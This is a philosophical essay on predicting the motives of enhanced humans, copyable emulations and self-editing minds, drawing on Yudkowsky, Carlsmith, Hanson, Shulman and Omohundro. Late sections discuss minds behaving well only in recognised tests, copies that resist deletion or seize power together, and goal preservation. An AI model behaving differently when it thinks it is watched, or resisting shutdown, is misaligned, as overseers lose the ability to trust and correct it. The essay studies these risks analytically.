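Suppose a surgeon wants to cause her patients as little pain as possible. After she is enhanced, she understands the brain well enough to see that she had been using "pain" for three separate processes: a sensation, the patient's dislike of it, and the memory of it. They usually occur together, so she has never had to choose between them. Now she has three drugs for an hour-long operation.

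| | Minutes of sensation | Minutes the patient minds it | Minutes the patient remembers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Drug 2 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Drug 3 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

Each drug causes the least pain if you count only one of the three processes, and that process is different for each drug. The surgeon's colleagues know she is as compassionate as ever, but they can't predict her choice from that alone. More facts about the drugs wouldn't help her either, because the table already contains everything relevant. She has to decide what she cares about. Her colleagues might reasonably guess that she will care most about whether patients mind the sensation, and so choose drug 2, but they would still be guessing how she will reinterpret her goal.

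Most people avoid such crises by keeping their everyday picture of the world and using physics only where they need it. One of Dai's readers said that learning apples are made of atoms had not made them harder to eat. Dai calls this approach clever but doubts it would still work in a future full of unfamiliar kinds of mind.

LessWrong gives losing faith in God as a clear human example. Dai considers it a mild one at most, because someone who stops believing still has the same picture of themselves, other people and matter. Another reader was depressed for about two weeks after concluding that the universe has no meaning, then realised they still cared about things and ended up enjoying life more than before. That suggests motives can outlast the beliefs that seemed to justify them. But this reader could return to an everyday picture of the world that was otherwise intact, and an enhanced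 person might not be able to.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky's 2004 paper proposed, roughly, that an extremely powerful artificial intelligence should do for humanity what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were. Somebody would have to work out what people would want under those conditions, and Yudkowsky described three measures of how the answer could be unsatisfactory. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them, but they help specify what might be unpredictable about an enhanced person.

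*Spread* is how unpredictable the better-informed self's wishes are. There is some spread if there is a 30 per cent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, and none if you certainly will or certainly won't.

*Muddle* is how much a person's wishes conflict. Suppose you wouldn't want a banana if you got one tomorrow, but you would complain if you didn't. Your wishes are muddled, even though anyone can predict that you will be unhappy either way.

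*Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the wishes to your present self. At a short distance, you would readily agree once you heard the explanation. At a medium distance, you would need a long education before the wishes seemed obvious. At a long distance, you would find them incomprehensible.

How hard a wish is to understand (its distance) is separate from how hard it is to predict (its spread). Yudkowsky imagines an 80 per cent chance that our remote future selves will place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we couldn't grasp. We could predict that quite confidently without understanding it. Conversely, a woman might be equally likely to settle in either of two cities, and her reasons for choosing either would make sense to any of her friends.

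If an enhanced woman's wishes are merely distant, she can tell us what they are, and we can predict her reasonably well without understanding why she has them. If they have a lot of spread, she may not be able to tell us, because she may not know yet. Yudkowsky also counts as spread the uncertainty in wishes that depend on undiscovered facts or on calculations too long to carry out, and a better observer could reduce that part. If her wishes are muddled, they don't add up to a single goal, so we might know every one of them and still not know what she will do.

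Suppose the understanding of the woman whose father keeps falling could improve in 100 equally likely ways. In 90 of them she would let him live as he likes, and in 10 she would keep him safe. The spread is small. The distance is also short, because her friend would see the point of either choice. But she might blame herself whether he fell or she kept him indoors. Her friend could predict her decision fairly well, and also that she would feel guilty about it.

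A person's wish to become better can make them easier or harder to predict. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City but would predictably move to Australia if they were nicer. But someone who hasn't decided what kind of person to be may be unpredictable in the many later decisions that depend on that choice. So anyone trying to predict an enhanced friend should find out what her ideals are and how firmly she holds them.

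It is probably easier to predict what she won't want than what she will. Yudkowsky thinks we should be much more willing to listen to our distant future selves when they tell us to stop than when they recommend something specific that we can't understand. His advice is about trust, but a similar rule works for forecasting. The friend can be very confident that the enhanced woman won't want her father to suffer, and much less confident about what she will want for his birthday.

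### Is the better-informed self still a guide to the original?

Philosophers were asking what people would want if they knew more long before anyone applied the idea to machines. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, mentions a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart but doesn't know that they are incompatible. The marriage would fail, so getting what she wants wouldn't be good for her. According to full-information accounts, what is good for her is what she would want if she were fully informed. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's version, in which what matters is what her fully informed self would want her *actual* self to want.

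These theories concern what is good for people, not what they will do, but they depend on a close connection between the original person and the informed one. Using a person's present motives to predict what they will want after enhancement depends on the same connection.

The philosopher Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that the connection is too weak. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her article, the first of her two main objections is that your informed self might care about things that mean nothing to you. Suppose someone freely points out her friends' faults. To fully grasp how uncomfortable this makes them, her informed self would have to empathise with them. If she has no empathy herself, she may not care what her empathetic self wants for her, just as someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order the chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would.

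If Rosati is right, we can't neatly separate better beliefs from changed motives. If a tactless woman has to feel some of her friends' discomfort to understand it, she gains a new motive along with the knowledge. But it isn't obvious that understanding a feeling requires sharing it. A good con artist may know very well how his victims will feel without sympathising with them.

Rosati's other objection is that a fully informed adviser may be impossible. We can compare two flavours of ice cream because eating one doesn't turn us into a different sort of person. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of stubborn insensitivity is different, because only a certain sort of person can fully appreciate each life. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to adapt so completely to each that they would have no personality of their own on which to base a preference.

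Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He also points out that her objections apply only to an adviser who knows everything, not to one who knows everything the person is *capable* of knowing. An enhanced human would be more like the second adviser, since she could learn much more than we can but would still be one person with one life.

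Rosati raises a related worry that our ideals about what sort of person to be may conflict with our present motives. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu answers by proposing that we count those ideals among a person's motives. That would also help a forecaster. If the tactless woman has always wished she were kinder, we should expect her enhanced self to be kinder, but that change would be more surprising if she is proud of her bluntness.

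Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the full-information approach is unworkable. In *Against utilitarianism*, the writer Gwern summarises Sobel's argument, which is about how the informed self could know what all her possible lives are like. If she learns by living them one after another, she reaches the hundredth life with memories of 99 others, so she may not experience it as someone would who had known only that life. If she instead forgets each life before starting the next, she may judge the lives differently at different times, and there is no obvious way to combine her judgments.

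Gwern also describes several replies. Stephen Campbell thinks the informed self could rank lives by comparing them in pairs, much as we rank flavours of ice cream, and that the ranking could be accurate without being perfectly precise. Anton Tupa thinks she could judge a life from the facts about it, without having to see it from the inside. A reader suggests that some pairs of lives may have no correct ranking, just as there is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald.

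These seem to be good defences of the theory, but Campbell's and the reader's replies allow that a fully informed person might rank some lives only roughly or not at all, and we couldn't predict which of those lives she would choose. The problem with living the lives one after another also applies to real people. What someone learns first affects how she responds to what she learns next, so two equally well-informed versions of her might want different things.

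### Experiences that change what you want

The philosopher L. A. Paul (2014), in *Transformative Experience*, argues that we can't make some choices by imagining how each option would turn out. In one of her examples, you are offered the chance to become a vampire. You can't know what it is like to be one until you are, and becoming one would also change what you care about. All the vampires you know say that they love it, but they are judging by the preferences they have as vampires. Her main real-life example is having a first child. Parents often say that they couldn't have imagined it beforehand and that it changed their priorities.

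If Paul is right, someone considering enhancement can't decide by picturing her enhanced life and asking whether she would like it. Paul suggests that she can instead ask whether she wants to find out who she would become.

You can ask people who have already done it, or look at studies of how they felt afterwards. Paul worries that someone who chose a life based only on such averages would be ignoring her own point of view, but this is less of a problem for predicting than for choosing. We can confidently predict that a pregnant friend will love her baby, even if neither she nor we can imagine what that will feel like, because billions of people have had children. The first people to be enhanced would have no such record to consult, though the thousandth would be in a much better position.

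Some changes in preference leave a person worse off whichever option she takes. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes someone who knows that if she marries she will prefer being single, and that if she stays single she will prefer being married. Someone might similarly miss her ordinary mind if she accepted an enhancement, and regret turning it down if she did not. Her friends could predict that she would be dissatisfied either way without being able to say what she "really" wanted.

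### Does reflection lead to one place?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that thinking things through must lead a person to one particular set of wants. In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, he considers Yudkowsky's argument about machines. A false belief leads to wrong predictions, which give a mind a chance to correct it, but nothing corrects a mind's wants in the same way. A mind that resolved its contradictions might therefore settle on any of many consistent sets of wants. Carlsmith asks why this shouldn't also be true of people, who have conflicting impulses too.

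Elsewhere, Carlsmith imagines a novel that turns its readers into egoists although it contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She would call the change brainwashing before reading the novel and insight afterwards, so it is unclear whether we should include reading it when we ask what she would value after learning everything relevant.

On the view Carlsmith is examining, the right values for her are the ones she would reach by a suitable process, so she can't settle this by checking which set of values is correct. The facts alone don't determine which process is suitable, including how much weight she should give to simple principles and how much to her gut reactions. She could use the process she now prefers, but she may be torn between several, or her preference may be a mistake. Letting her ideal self choose would be circular,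 because a brainwashed person may well approve of the brainwashing. Carlsmith concludes that people must partly create their values by choosing, rather than only discovering what an ideal self would want.

An enhanced woman will go through only one process, so a forecaster needs to predict where it takes her, not which process is ideal. But if the outcome depends on which novel she reads or whom she happens to meet first, the forecaster would have to predict those accidents too. Carlsmith accepts that they may not matter much, because many different processes might end in roughly the same place. Even if they didn't, their results would probably have a lot in common, and few seem likely to lead her to devote her life to something like eating bricks.

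Different people might also end up wanting different things. Carlsmith borrows the writer Scott Alexander's comparison of moral systems to train lines that share a track through the city and then go off to opposite ends of the map. Under most moral systems, we should give to charity and not steal from the poor. But with unlimited power, utilitarians who want as much happiness as possible would fill the universe with bliss, while those who only want as little suffering as possible might leave it empty. A person of each kind could fund the same hospital for 30 years without noticing how deeply they disagreed, so their good works would be a poor guide to what either would do with far greater abilities.

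The opposing view is that reflection would make people's values more alike. Humans have similar bodies, genes and brains, and many of their quarrels rest on factual mistakes that better-informed people wouldn't make. Yudkowsky's proposal relies on people agreeing about some things, but not everything, and he thought it quite unlikely that there is a single grand theory of what to value. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example that nearly everyone, however well informed, might want not to be turned into paperclips.

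Carlsmith calls the idea that people would strongly converge a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He doesn't claim to have refuted it, and he expects that a great many people would use enormous power far better than a machine that wanted only paperclips. His examples of divergence also involve someone rearranging the whole universe, and an enhanced woman with a job and neighbours might never face choices extreme enough for her values to diverge from other people's.

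### Ethicists and ethics students

We can't observe a fully informed person, but we can study people who think about values for a living. *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other fields about eight issues, including voting, giving to charity and keeping in touch with their mothers. The groups disagreed most about eating meat.

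| | Thought it bad to eat mammals regularly | Ate mammal meat at their last evening meal |
|---|---|---|
| Ethicists | 60% | 37% |
| Other philosophers | 45% | 33% |
| Other professors | 19% | 45% |

Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to disapprove of eating mammals, but only slightly less likely to have eaten mammal meat recently. They didn't behave clearly better than both other groups on any of the eight issues.

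Schönegger and Wagner (2019) repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again behaved no better than other academics on most issues. The exception was vegetarianism, where they held stricter views and reported acting on them.

Neither survey can show what reflection does to people, because those who already have strict views about meat may be more likely to become ethicists. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) avoided this problem in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* They assigned 1,332 students in large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article, could watch a video, and took part in a 50-minute discussion. The researchers then used campus restaurant receipts, rather than the students' own reports, to see what 495 of them bought.

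The share of purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent among students who had studied the ethics of eating meat, and stayed at 52 per cent among those who had studied charity. In a later questionnaire, 43 per cent of the first group agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the second.

A small amount of teaching changed some students' opinions and cut the students' meat purchases by about a seventh. The researchers couldn't tell which part of the teaching was responsible. The article may have given students new reasons, or the video may have stirred up sympathy they already had. Either way, a prediction that the students would go on eating as before would have been only slightly wrong.

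An enhanced person might think far longer and more clearly than these students, and change her views much more. She might also be better at acting on her conclusions. If an ethicist disapproves of eating meat but does it anyway, we can easily predict her behavior from her habits. If enhancement gave her more self-control, or if she were an emulation who could delete her craving for meat, her habits would be a less reliable guide and we would have to predict her conclusions instead.

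## What do human motives predict about a mind that can be copied?

Human motives predict fairly well what an emulation will care about, but much less well what she will do about it. Most of our motives involve "me" or "mine", and copying makes both words ambiguous. Self-interest, loyalty, fear of death and a sense of fairness all developed in people who each had one body, and nobody has yet had to work out how a person with a thousand copies should act on them.

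Suppose the woman whose father keeps falling becomes an emulation and copies herself until there are a thousand of her. They all remember the same childhood and love the same father, as her old friend predicted. But the friend may never have asked whether she wants her father to be well looked after or wants to look after him herself. While there was only one of her, either wish led her to visit him every Sunday. If she just wants him to have good care, one copy can visit while the other 999 do something else. If she wants to provide the care herself, all thousand copies will compete for time with him on Sundays.

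*Alignment as uploading with more steps* (Wyeth, 2025) gives a personal example of the second kind of wish. Wyeth wants to spend the next ten thousand years solving maths problems, rather than just have somebody solve them. Wyeth expects such wishes to be common, because people have to think about themselves to correct their own mistakes, and their values grow out of that way of thinking. If so, a forecaster will often face this ambiguity.

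### Values outside their usual conditions

In two posts from December 2018, listed in LessWrong's index *Human-AI Safety*, Wei Dai gives a more general reason to expect trouble. Programs that learn from examples have a well-known weakness. A program that has learned to recognise animals from daytime photographs may do badly at night, and someone who knows its faults can alter a picture very slightly to make it mistake a cat for a lorry. Dai sees no reason to think that human values are free of similar faults. If people gain power too quickly, or find themselves in very unfamiliar situations, their values may no longer apply or may give "essentially random answers".

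Dai had once assumed that such failures would be rare, like bugs in a mostly sound program. The comparison with machine learning suggested instead that people behave sensibly only in a small region of possible situations, and badly in many of the situations around it.

In one of Dai's examples, you discover that a computer game you are playing has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be sentient. Is it all right to switch the game off? What if you save it first, but never intend to resume it? What if two copies of the game, with identical creatures, are running on the same computer, and you switch off only one? Most people have strong feelings about killing but few about the last question, which an emulation with a thousand copies might have to answer about herself every day.

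One reader thought the comparison with machines was weaker than it seems. People can reason explicitly and notice when a situation is strange, and their reasoning has worked well in conditions very unlike those of their distant ancestors, whereas image programs can fail on pictures almost identical to the ones they learned from. Another reader put more trust in gut feelings, which may stop someone whose grand theory of society recommends killing a whole class of people. Dai agreed that reasoning and instinct can check each other, but pointed out that both can be wrong in the same direction, as may have happened with Nazism and cults.

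A third reader asked how anyone's values could be mistaken, since there is nothing else to measure them against. Dai replied that it doesn't seem right to treat random behaviour in strange conditions as what a person really values. A forecaster can leave that question open, because she only needs to know what the person will do. But if the person's instinct and reasoning disagree about switching off a copy, the forecaster has to guess which one the person will follow, without any record of how people have settled such questions before.

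Emulation alone need not take anyone far from familiar conditions. Dai suggests that an emulation could live in a safe, ordinary-looking virtual world with other people for company, and that this might make her more trustworthy than people exposed to real-world pressures. Making her life feel ordinary would be much harder if she had 999 copies.

### Does she count the others as herself?

Suppose a client offers to pay either £1,000 to the copy who did the work or £10 to each of the thousand copies. The worker will take the £1,000 if she regards only that one copy as herself, but if she regards all the copies as herself, she will choose £10 each, or £10,000 in total. Both choices are self-interested, so knowing that she is selfish doesn't help us predict which she will make.

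Even philosophers disagree about what counts as the same person. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys your body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third believed or leaned towards believing that you would survive, and slightly fewer that you would die. The survey question covers only "copy-descendants", the later people who continue from you. Two copies of the same woman are "copy-siblings", and neither continues from the other.

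A woman who cares only about her own future might therefore care equally about two copies she will make tomorrow, but once they exist, each might care only about herself. Shulman points out that the woman has a reason to prevent this. Since she cares equally about both, she will probably get more of what she wants if they also care about each other, so she would want to train them to do so. Her narrow self-interest could thus make the copies loyal to each other as a group.

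Wyeth expects to care roughly equally about future selves, whether they run on a brain or a computer, and almost as much about them after a split. Wyeth is also confident that a typical emulation would care about its original "at least a little bit". That is plausible, but it rests on people imagining how they would feel about a copy, since none of them has met one.

The fear of death gives an equally ambiguous prediction. Suppose the woman works best in the morning after a good night's sleep. Her operators could save her state then, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy when it finished. Shulman thinks this might multiply an emulation's output several times over for tasks that take less than an hour. If the woman identifies with the whole series of copies, deletion may seem no worse than forgetting a drunken evening. If she identifies only with the copy now running,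 deletion means her death, and she will want to escape.

She might also accept deletion for reasons unrelated to what she counts as herself. As Shulman notes, a soldier who would die for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times, if other copies could take over her projects and commitments. And she might change her mind after the split. On Monday, before it happens, she can agree to the plan knowing that some version of her will continue. At noon on Tuesday, the copy facing deletion remembers agreeing, but she is not the version that will continue.

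Copying also makes it unclear who owns what. If the woman bought a flat before she was emulated, a thousand people remember signing the contract. Each may strictly respect property and still believe that the flat is hers. Wyeth imagines an original who forces an emulation to work constantly for no reward, until the emulation breaks out and tries to steal the original's life, which the emulation considers her own.

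The human sense of fairness lets us predict that emulations will argue about voting, but it doesn't settle who should get a vote. Dearnaley, in *3. Uploading*, proposes that a person and all her copies share one vote, and considers this the only good solution that fits the human sense of fairness. Otherwise a woman with a thousand copies could outvote a village. But a copy who had lived apart from the others for ten years, and disagreed with them about politics, could say that it was unfair to make her share. One of Dearnaley's readers also objected that for much of history, slaves and other nearly powerless people were in the majority, so a sense of fairness evidently doesn't guarantee anyone a vote.

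### Forecasting a society of emulations

The economist Robin Hanson, who in 1998 disputed Vinge's idea of an opaque wall, thinks we can predict a great deal. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) assumes that emulations become cheap to make, and uses standard results from physics, computer science and the social sciences to work out what would follow. He also assumes that brains remain too poorly understood for anyone to reorganise an emulation's mind beyond a limited number of tweaks. Emulations would therefore keep mostly the human range of desires, "even when those desires are no longer functional", as he told Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*.

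For example, Hanson expects nearly all wages to fall to within about four times the cost of running an emulation. Suppose a skilled emulation can earn £50 an hour, and the computer she runs on costs £5 an hour to rent. Anyone who starts another copy makes a profit of £45 an hour, so people keep starting copies. The extra workers push wages down, and the demand for computers pushes rents up, until little profit is left.

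Vinge's Principle doesn't rule out this forecast, because the forecast doesn't depend on what any particular emulation will do. Even if most emulations don't want to make copies, a few willing ones are enough, provided nobody stops them. Hanson accepts that strong global regulation of copying could stop them.

He rejects the claim that we can't foresee the social behaviour of creatures smarter than ourselves. In *Finale*, the last chapter of the book, he argues that if this were true, social scientists should be worse at predicting people who are smarter than the typical social scientist, and he thinks they are not. His argument is reasonable for predictions of averages, such as the average wage, but less convincing for individual choices, since the weaker students in the Arizona guessing game failed to adjust to stronger opponents.

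Some of Hanson's other forecasts rely more on motives. He expects all the copies of one person to form a "clan", whose members trust each other more than family members or identical twins do today. Clans would borrow money together, share legal liability and act together in politics. He also expects most emulations to be comfortable with making copies that last a working day or less, and to see the end of such a copy as something they choose not to remember. To expect this, he has to assume that most of them identify with more than the copy that is running.

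In the review *Robin Hanson, The Age of Em*, Musgrave draws a gloomier conclusion from similar motives. If emulations worry about status, are loyal to clans and want to protect their intellectual property, they will often quarrel over things that are hard to divide, which should make war more likely. Loyalty that keeps the peace within a clan could also make the clan dangerous to others, so we can't predict how often emulations will fight just from knowing that they are loyal.

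### Who gets to be an emulation?

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), says Hanson often argues that because emulations are copies of people, they will typically do what people typically do in the same situation. This argument works only if the emulations are copies of typical people, and Hanson doesn't expect them to be. He told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that most would be copies of "the best few hundred humans". In the book he compares them to billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists.

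Caplan thinks employers would prefer the most "robot-like" people and treat them as slaves. He wrote in another piece for Econlib that, if so, at least 90 per cent of Hanson's details are wrong, and that no standard academic theory predicts which people employers would choose. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson set aside four claims as misreadings or otherwise unsuitable, and counted 12 disagreements among the remaining 19. Six of the disagreements, almost a third of the 19 claims, came from Caplan's belief that emulations would be docile, which is an assumption about whom employers would copy and how they would motivate them.

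Hanson replied that the best evidence is about the most productive people today, and the ones he knows are nothing like robots. In *Caplan Debate Status*, he adds that slavery has been rare in history and isn't especially productive in modern jobs, though Caplan considered Soviet nuclear scientists a powerful counterexample. Hanson has better evidence about present-day work, but it may not settle the matter, because employers today can't search for one brilliant and unusually docile person and then hire her a million times.

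The typical behaviour of emulations can change even if no individual changes. Suppose there are 1,000 emulations of different people. 990 refuse to make copies, while the other ten are happy to, and their numbers double every month. After seven months there are 1,280 emulations from those ten originals, a majority of the population. After ten months there are 10,240, or 91 per cent. A forecaster who interviewed the first thousand would correctly find that 99 per cent refuse to copy themselves, but would be wrong to predict that most later emulations would refuse too.

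The forecaster could have done better by asking which people would be copied most. If nearly all the emulations are copies of a few hundred people, she can also study those people closely. She would then know the society's members much better than anyone knows the members of a society today, though she would learn little from them about people in general.

### Groups with a single aim

Shulman expects competition to favour emulations that accept deletion. When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, a slightly more productive group can outbid others for computers, and emulations that refuse to be replaced may be unable to pay their running costs. This would produce what Shulman calls *superorganisms*, groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for a shared aim. Such a group could also educate a million copies in different ways, use the best student as the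 template for the next generation and delete the rest.

Members of a group copied from one emulated person would be unusually easy to predict from one another, because they would all start from the same saved state, with the same motives. The group could also replace each of them with a fresh copy before she had time to change. Shulman suggests that a government could staff its whole army, police force and civil service with such copies. It could then enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny, depending on whose saved state it used and what that person wanted.

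Predictions based on ordinary human fears could fail badly. Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either could wipe out the other by striking first, but retaliation would destroy 90 per cent of the attacker's own inhabitants. That risk of death would deter most people, but it might not deter a superorganism, which deletes and replaces members every day anyway and could replace those it lost as soon as it had rebuilt the hardware.

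Hanson doubts that such groups would get very large. In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, he points out that organisms and human organisations are much better at sharing values on a small scale than on a large one. For example, a brain is more united than a family, and a firm more than a nation. Copies that do different jobs will adapt differently, and what they learn may be hard to merge into one mind. A group that keeps replacing its members with the same saved state avoids this problem, but its members stop learning from their work.

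Hanson also thinks that emulations could get most of the benefits from contracts and property rights. Before a copy is made, the person it will come from can agree that it will start with certain resources and that its life will end when it can no longer pay for itself. This would favour people who accept such terms peacefully, even if they are not devoted to a group. Hanson does expect workers copied from the same highly trained emulation to agree on values somewhat more easily, so his dispute with Shulman is mostly about scale. I find Hanson more persuasive about jobs in which workers need to keep learning, and Shulman more persuasive about jobs, such as guarding a building, in which it matters more that the worker never changes.

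### Evidence from twins

Identical twins are the closest thing we have to copies of a person, though they are far from exact copies. In *Cooperation and competition between twins*, Segal and Hershberger (1999) had 59 identical and 37 fraternal pairs, aged 10 to 82, play a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players each choose whether to cooperate. Each earns more by refusing, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both refuse than if both cooperate. Identical twins cooperated more often than fraternal twins and kept it up more consistently.

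Loh and Elliott (1998), in *Cooperation and competition as a function of zygosity*, also found that identical and fraternal twins cooperated and competed differently. They studied 55 pairs of young children in Singapore. Another study, *Tacit coordination in monozygotic twins, dizygotic twins and virtual twins*, tested whether children aged 7 to 13 could agree on answers without discussing them. The 53 identical pairs agreed more than the 85 fraternal pairs or the 42 pairs of unrelated siblings of the same age. Two copies of an adult should find this even easier, since each could predict the other's answer by asking herself what she would say.

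The twin studies give some support to Hanson's prediction that copies in the same clan would trust each other. Copies might cooperate even more than twins, since they would share every memory up to the moment of the split as well as their genes. But they could also have conflicts that twins don't. Two copies could both remember owning the same possessions, having the same friends and marrying the same husband, and one might be asked to accept deletion because the other would carry on. The twin studies don't show what copies would do in such conflicts.

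### How soon would a copy drift away?

Copies that begin with identical motives will have different experiences. Wyeth thinks some people's emulations could be almost perfectly devoted to what the original wanted, but accepts that an emulation would drift from its original unless someone took steps to prevent it. The emulation would have to keep studying the original just to keep understanding her goals. Wyeth suspects that in most cases the close agreement would eventually break down, and the emulation would care about its original only a little, or perhaps not at all.

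This would happen sooner by the original's clock if the emulation ran faster. A friend back from a two-week holiday could find that an emulation running at a thousand times normal speed had lived 38 years since they last spoke. The values of the gifted children who answered the Study of Values twice changed a good deal in only 20 years, though adults presumably change less.

One of Wyeth's readers felt that their values had changed in ten years, and expected a fast copy to diverge quickly. Wyeth replied that people usually endorse such changes, and described feeling protective and affectionate towards the Wyeth of 10 or 15 years ago. Another reader could easily imagine being horrified by what they might become after hundreds of years. These views are compatible, because an emulation might remain fond of the original and want to keep her safe, as we might with a younger self, while pursuing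 goals that the original would hate. Her affection would give us some reassurance about how she would treat the original, but little about her other plans. Experience alone could cause this drift, before she made any deliberate changes to her mind.

### Trying out a copy first

Copying also lets forecasters see what an emulated person does in many situations from the same starting point, which they can't do with an ordinary person. Running an exact copy ahead of the original requires giving it exactly the inputs the original will receive, as we saw with the emulation about to negotiate. Forecasters could try something less ambitious and estimate how often she does something harmful. Shulman suggests putting copies through thorough psychological tests and staged situations, and observing their software directly.

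Suppose the operators start 3,000 copies and give each a different opportunity to gain something by a harmful choice, and none of them takes it. If the true rate of harmful choices were 0.1 per cent, the chance of this result would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or just under 5 per cent, and at any higher rate it would be smaller. The operators can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 0.1 per cent. More generally, if a large number of trials produces no harmful choices, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate is about three divided by the number of trials.

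A 0.1 per cent rate of harmful choices might be good enough for a single person. But if a thousand copies each have one opportunity a day to make such a choice, together they would make an average of one harmful choice a day. To be equally confident that the copies would average no more than one every ten years, the operators would need about 11 million trials without a harmful choice.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the emulation is deterministic and the operators give 3,000 identical copies the same inputs, every copy will do the same thing, and the operators will learn no more than they would from one. They therefore have to vary the situations, and the 0.1 per cent applies only to situations like the ones they tried. If they tested how she handles money, the result puts no upper bound on how often she would misuse an army.

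Some situations are also hard to stage convincingly. Hanson expects emulations to agree to occasional tests in simulations they can't distinguish from reality. Whenever something unusual happened, an emulation would suspect a test and behave especially well. That would be useful if she stayed just as suspicious in real emergencies. But a more intelligent emulation might be better at recognising real emergencies, and then her good behaviour in tests would be a poor guide to how she would act in them.

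Trials could reveal some kinds of drift, too. At a thousand times normal speed, a copy can live through a year in about nine hours, so the operators could see how a year in a new job changes her before they offer it to other copies. They would also need to simulate the people she would work with. According to Hanson, emulations could get a good picture of their own futures by watching older copies in the same jobs. Before a transformative experience, such as becoming a parent, an emulation could ask a copy of herself what it was like, whereas a person can only ask other people. The copy's preferences might have changed by then, though.

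If the trials miss a fault, copying makes the consequences more extreme. Suppose each of a thousand different officials has an independent 1 per cent chance of being someone who would seize power if given the opportunity. We should expect about ten such people, and the other 990 could try to stop them. If the thousand officials are all recent copies of one person with the same 1 per cent chance, there is a 99 per cent chance that none of them would seize power and a 1 per cent chance that they all would. The average is still ten, but if they all would, there would be no other officials to stop them.

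## Would a mind that can edit its own motives keep them?

The usual answer is that such a mind would keep its motives, because it would judge any change to them by the motives it has now. In Yudkowsky's example, Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. As *Preference stability* explains, he refuses because he expects that he would then murder people, which he doesn't want to happen. He might not regret taking the pill afterwards, but he has to decide with his present motives.

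If this is right, an emulation who can rewrite her own mind might be easier to predict than an ordinary person. Ordinary people's wants change without their intending it, but she could watch for such changes and undo them.

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, extended the argument to nearly any advanced goal-seeking system. In a talk about the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagined a system that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. Such a change would affect everything the system did from then on. Omohundro therefore expected these systems to study themselves and work out exactly what their goals are before changing anything.

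He allowed three exceptions. Two are rather technical: a system might have a goal about its own goals, or its goals might take up so much memory that it deletes the parts it doesn't expect to need. The third could easily apply to people. Suppose an emulation often negotiates with people who might cheat her. If she gave herself a strong desire for revenge and let them inspect her mind to confirm it, they would be less likely to cheat her. She would make this edit to serve her present goals, but it would give her a motive her friends had never seen in her, and she might keep it long after the negotiations ended.

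### Is there anything irrational about dropping a goal?

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that a rational agent has no general need to preserve its goals. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this desire overnight. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, while she wants a blue wall, and stops on the second, when she no longer wants one. So she never fails to pursue a goal she has at the time.

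In the LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem*, a critic replied that Marian goes wrong when she decides against the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that her decision will prevent it. The critic seems right if what Marian wants is a blue wall. But if she only wants to do whatever she feels like doing each day, she has made no mistake.

People have wants of both kinds. Parents want their children to be safe in ten years, whether or not they themselves still care by then, so they would press a button that kept them caring. Someone who enjoys jazz wants to hear it only while she enjoys it, and she loses nothing if she comes to prefer opera. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* describes a man who developed a love of Johnny Cash after having electrodes implanted for obsessive-compulsive disorder. He listened with pleasure,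 without feeling compelled to. Few people would refuse a treatment to avoid such a change in taste.

We should therefore expect a self-editing mind to guard some of its motives and be fairly relaxed about changes to the others. We shouldn't expect it to be relaxed about all of them because, as another reader pointed out, an agent that always judged the future by the goals it would have at the time would want to swap its goals for ones that are very easy to meet.

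### Motives that people would like to lose

The story of Gandhi's pill is simple because only one of his motives matters to the decision, and he knows exactly what the pill does. Real people have conflicting motives, including some they wish they didn't have. A man who is ashamed of his jealousy might pay a lot for a pill that removed it. The argument for preservation predicts that he would take the pill, since his other motives conflict with the jealousy. It gives us reason to expect a person to keep a motive only if their other motives support it.

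Which motives a person keeps may depend on when she edits them. Suppose an ambitious woman feels guilty about neglecting her father. After a good day at work she might delete the guilt, and after a bad visit to her father she might tone down the ambition. Either edit would serve motives she really has. But whichever edit she makes first weakens her motive for making the other, so she may never make it. Her friends could know both motives well and still not know which would survive.

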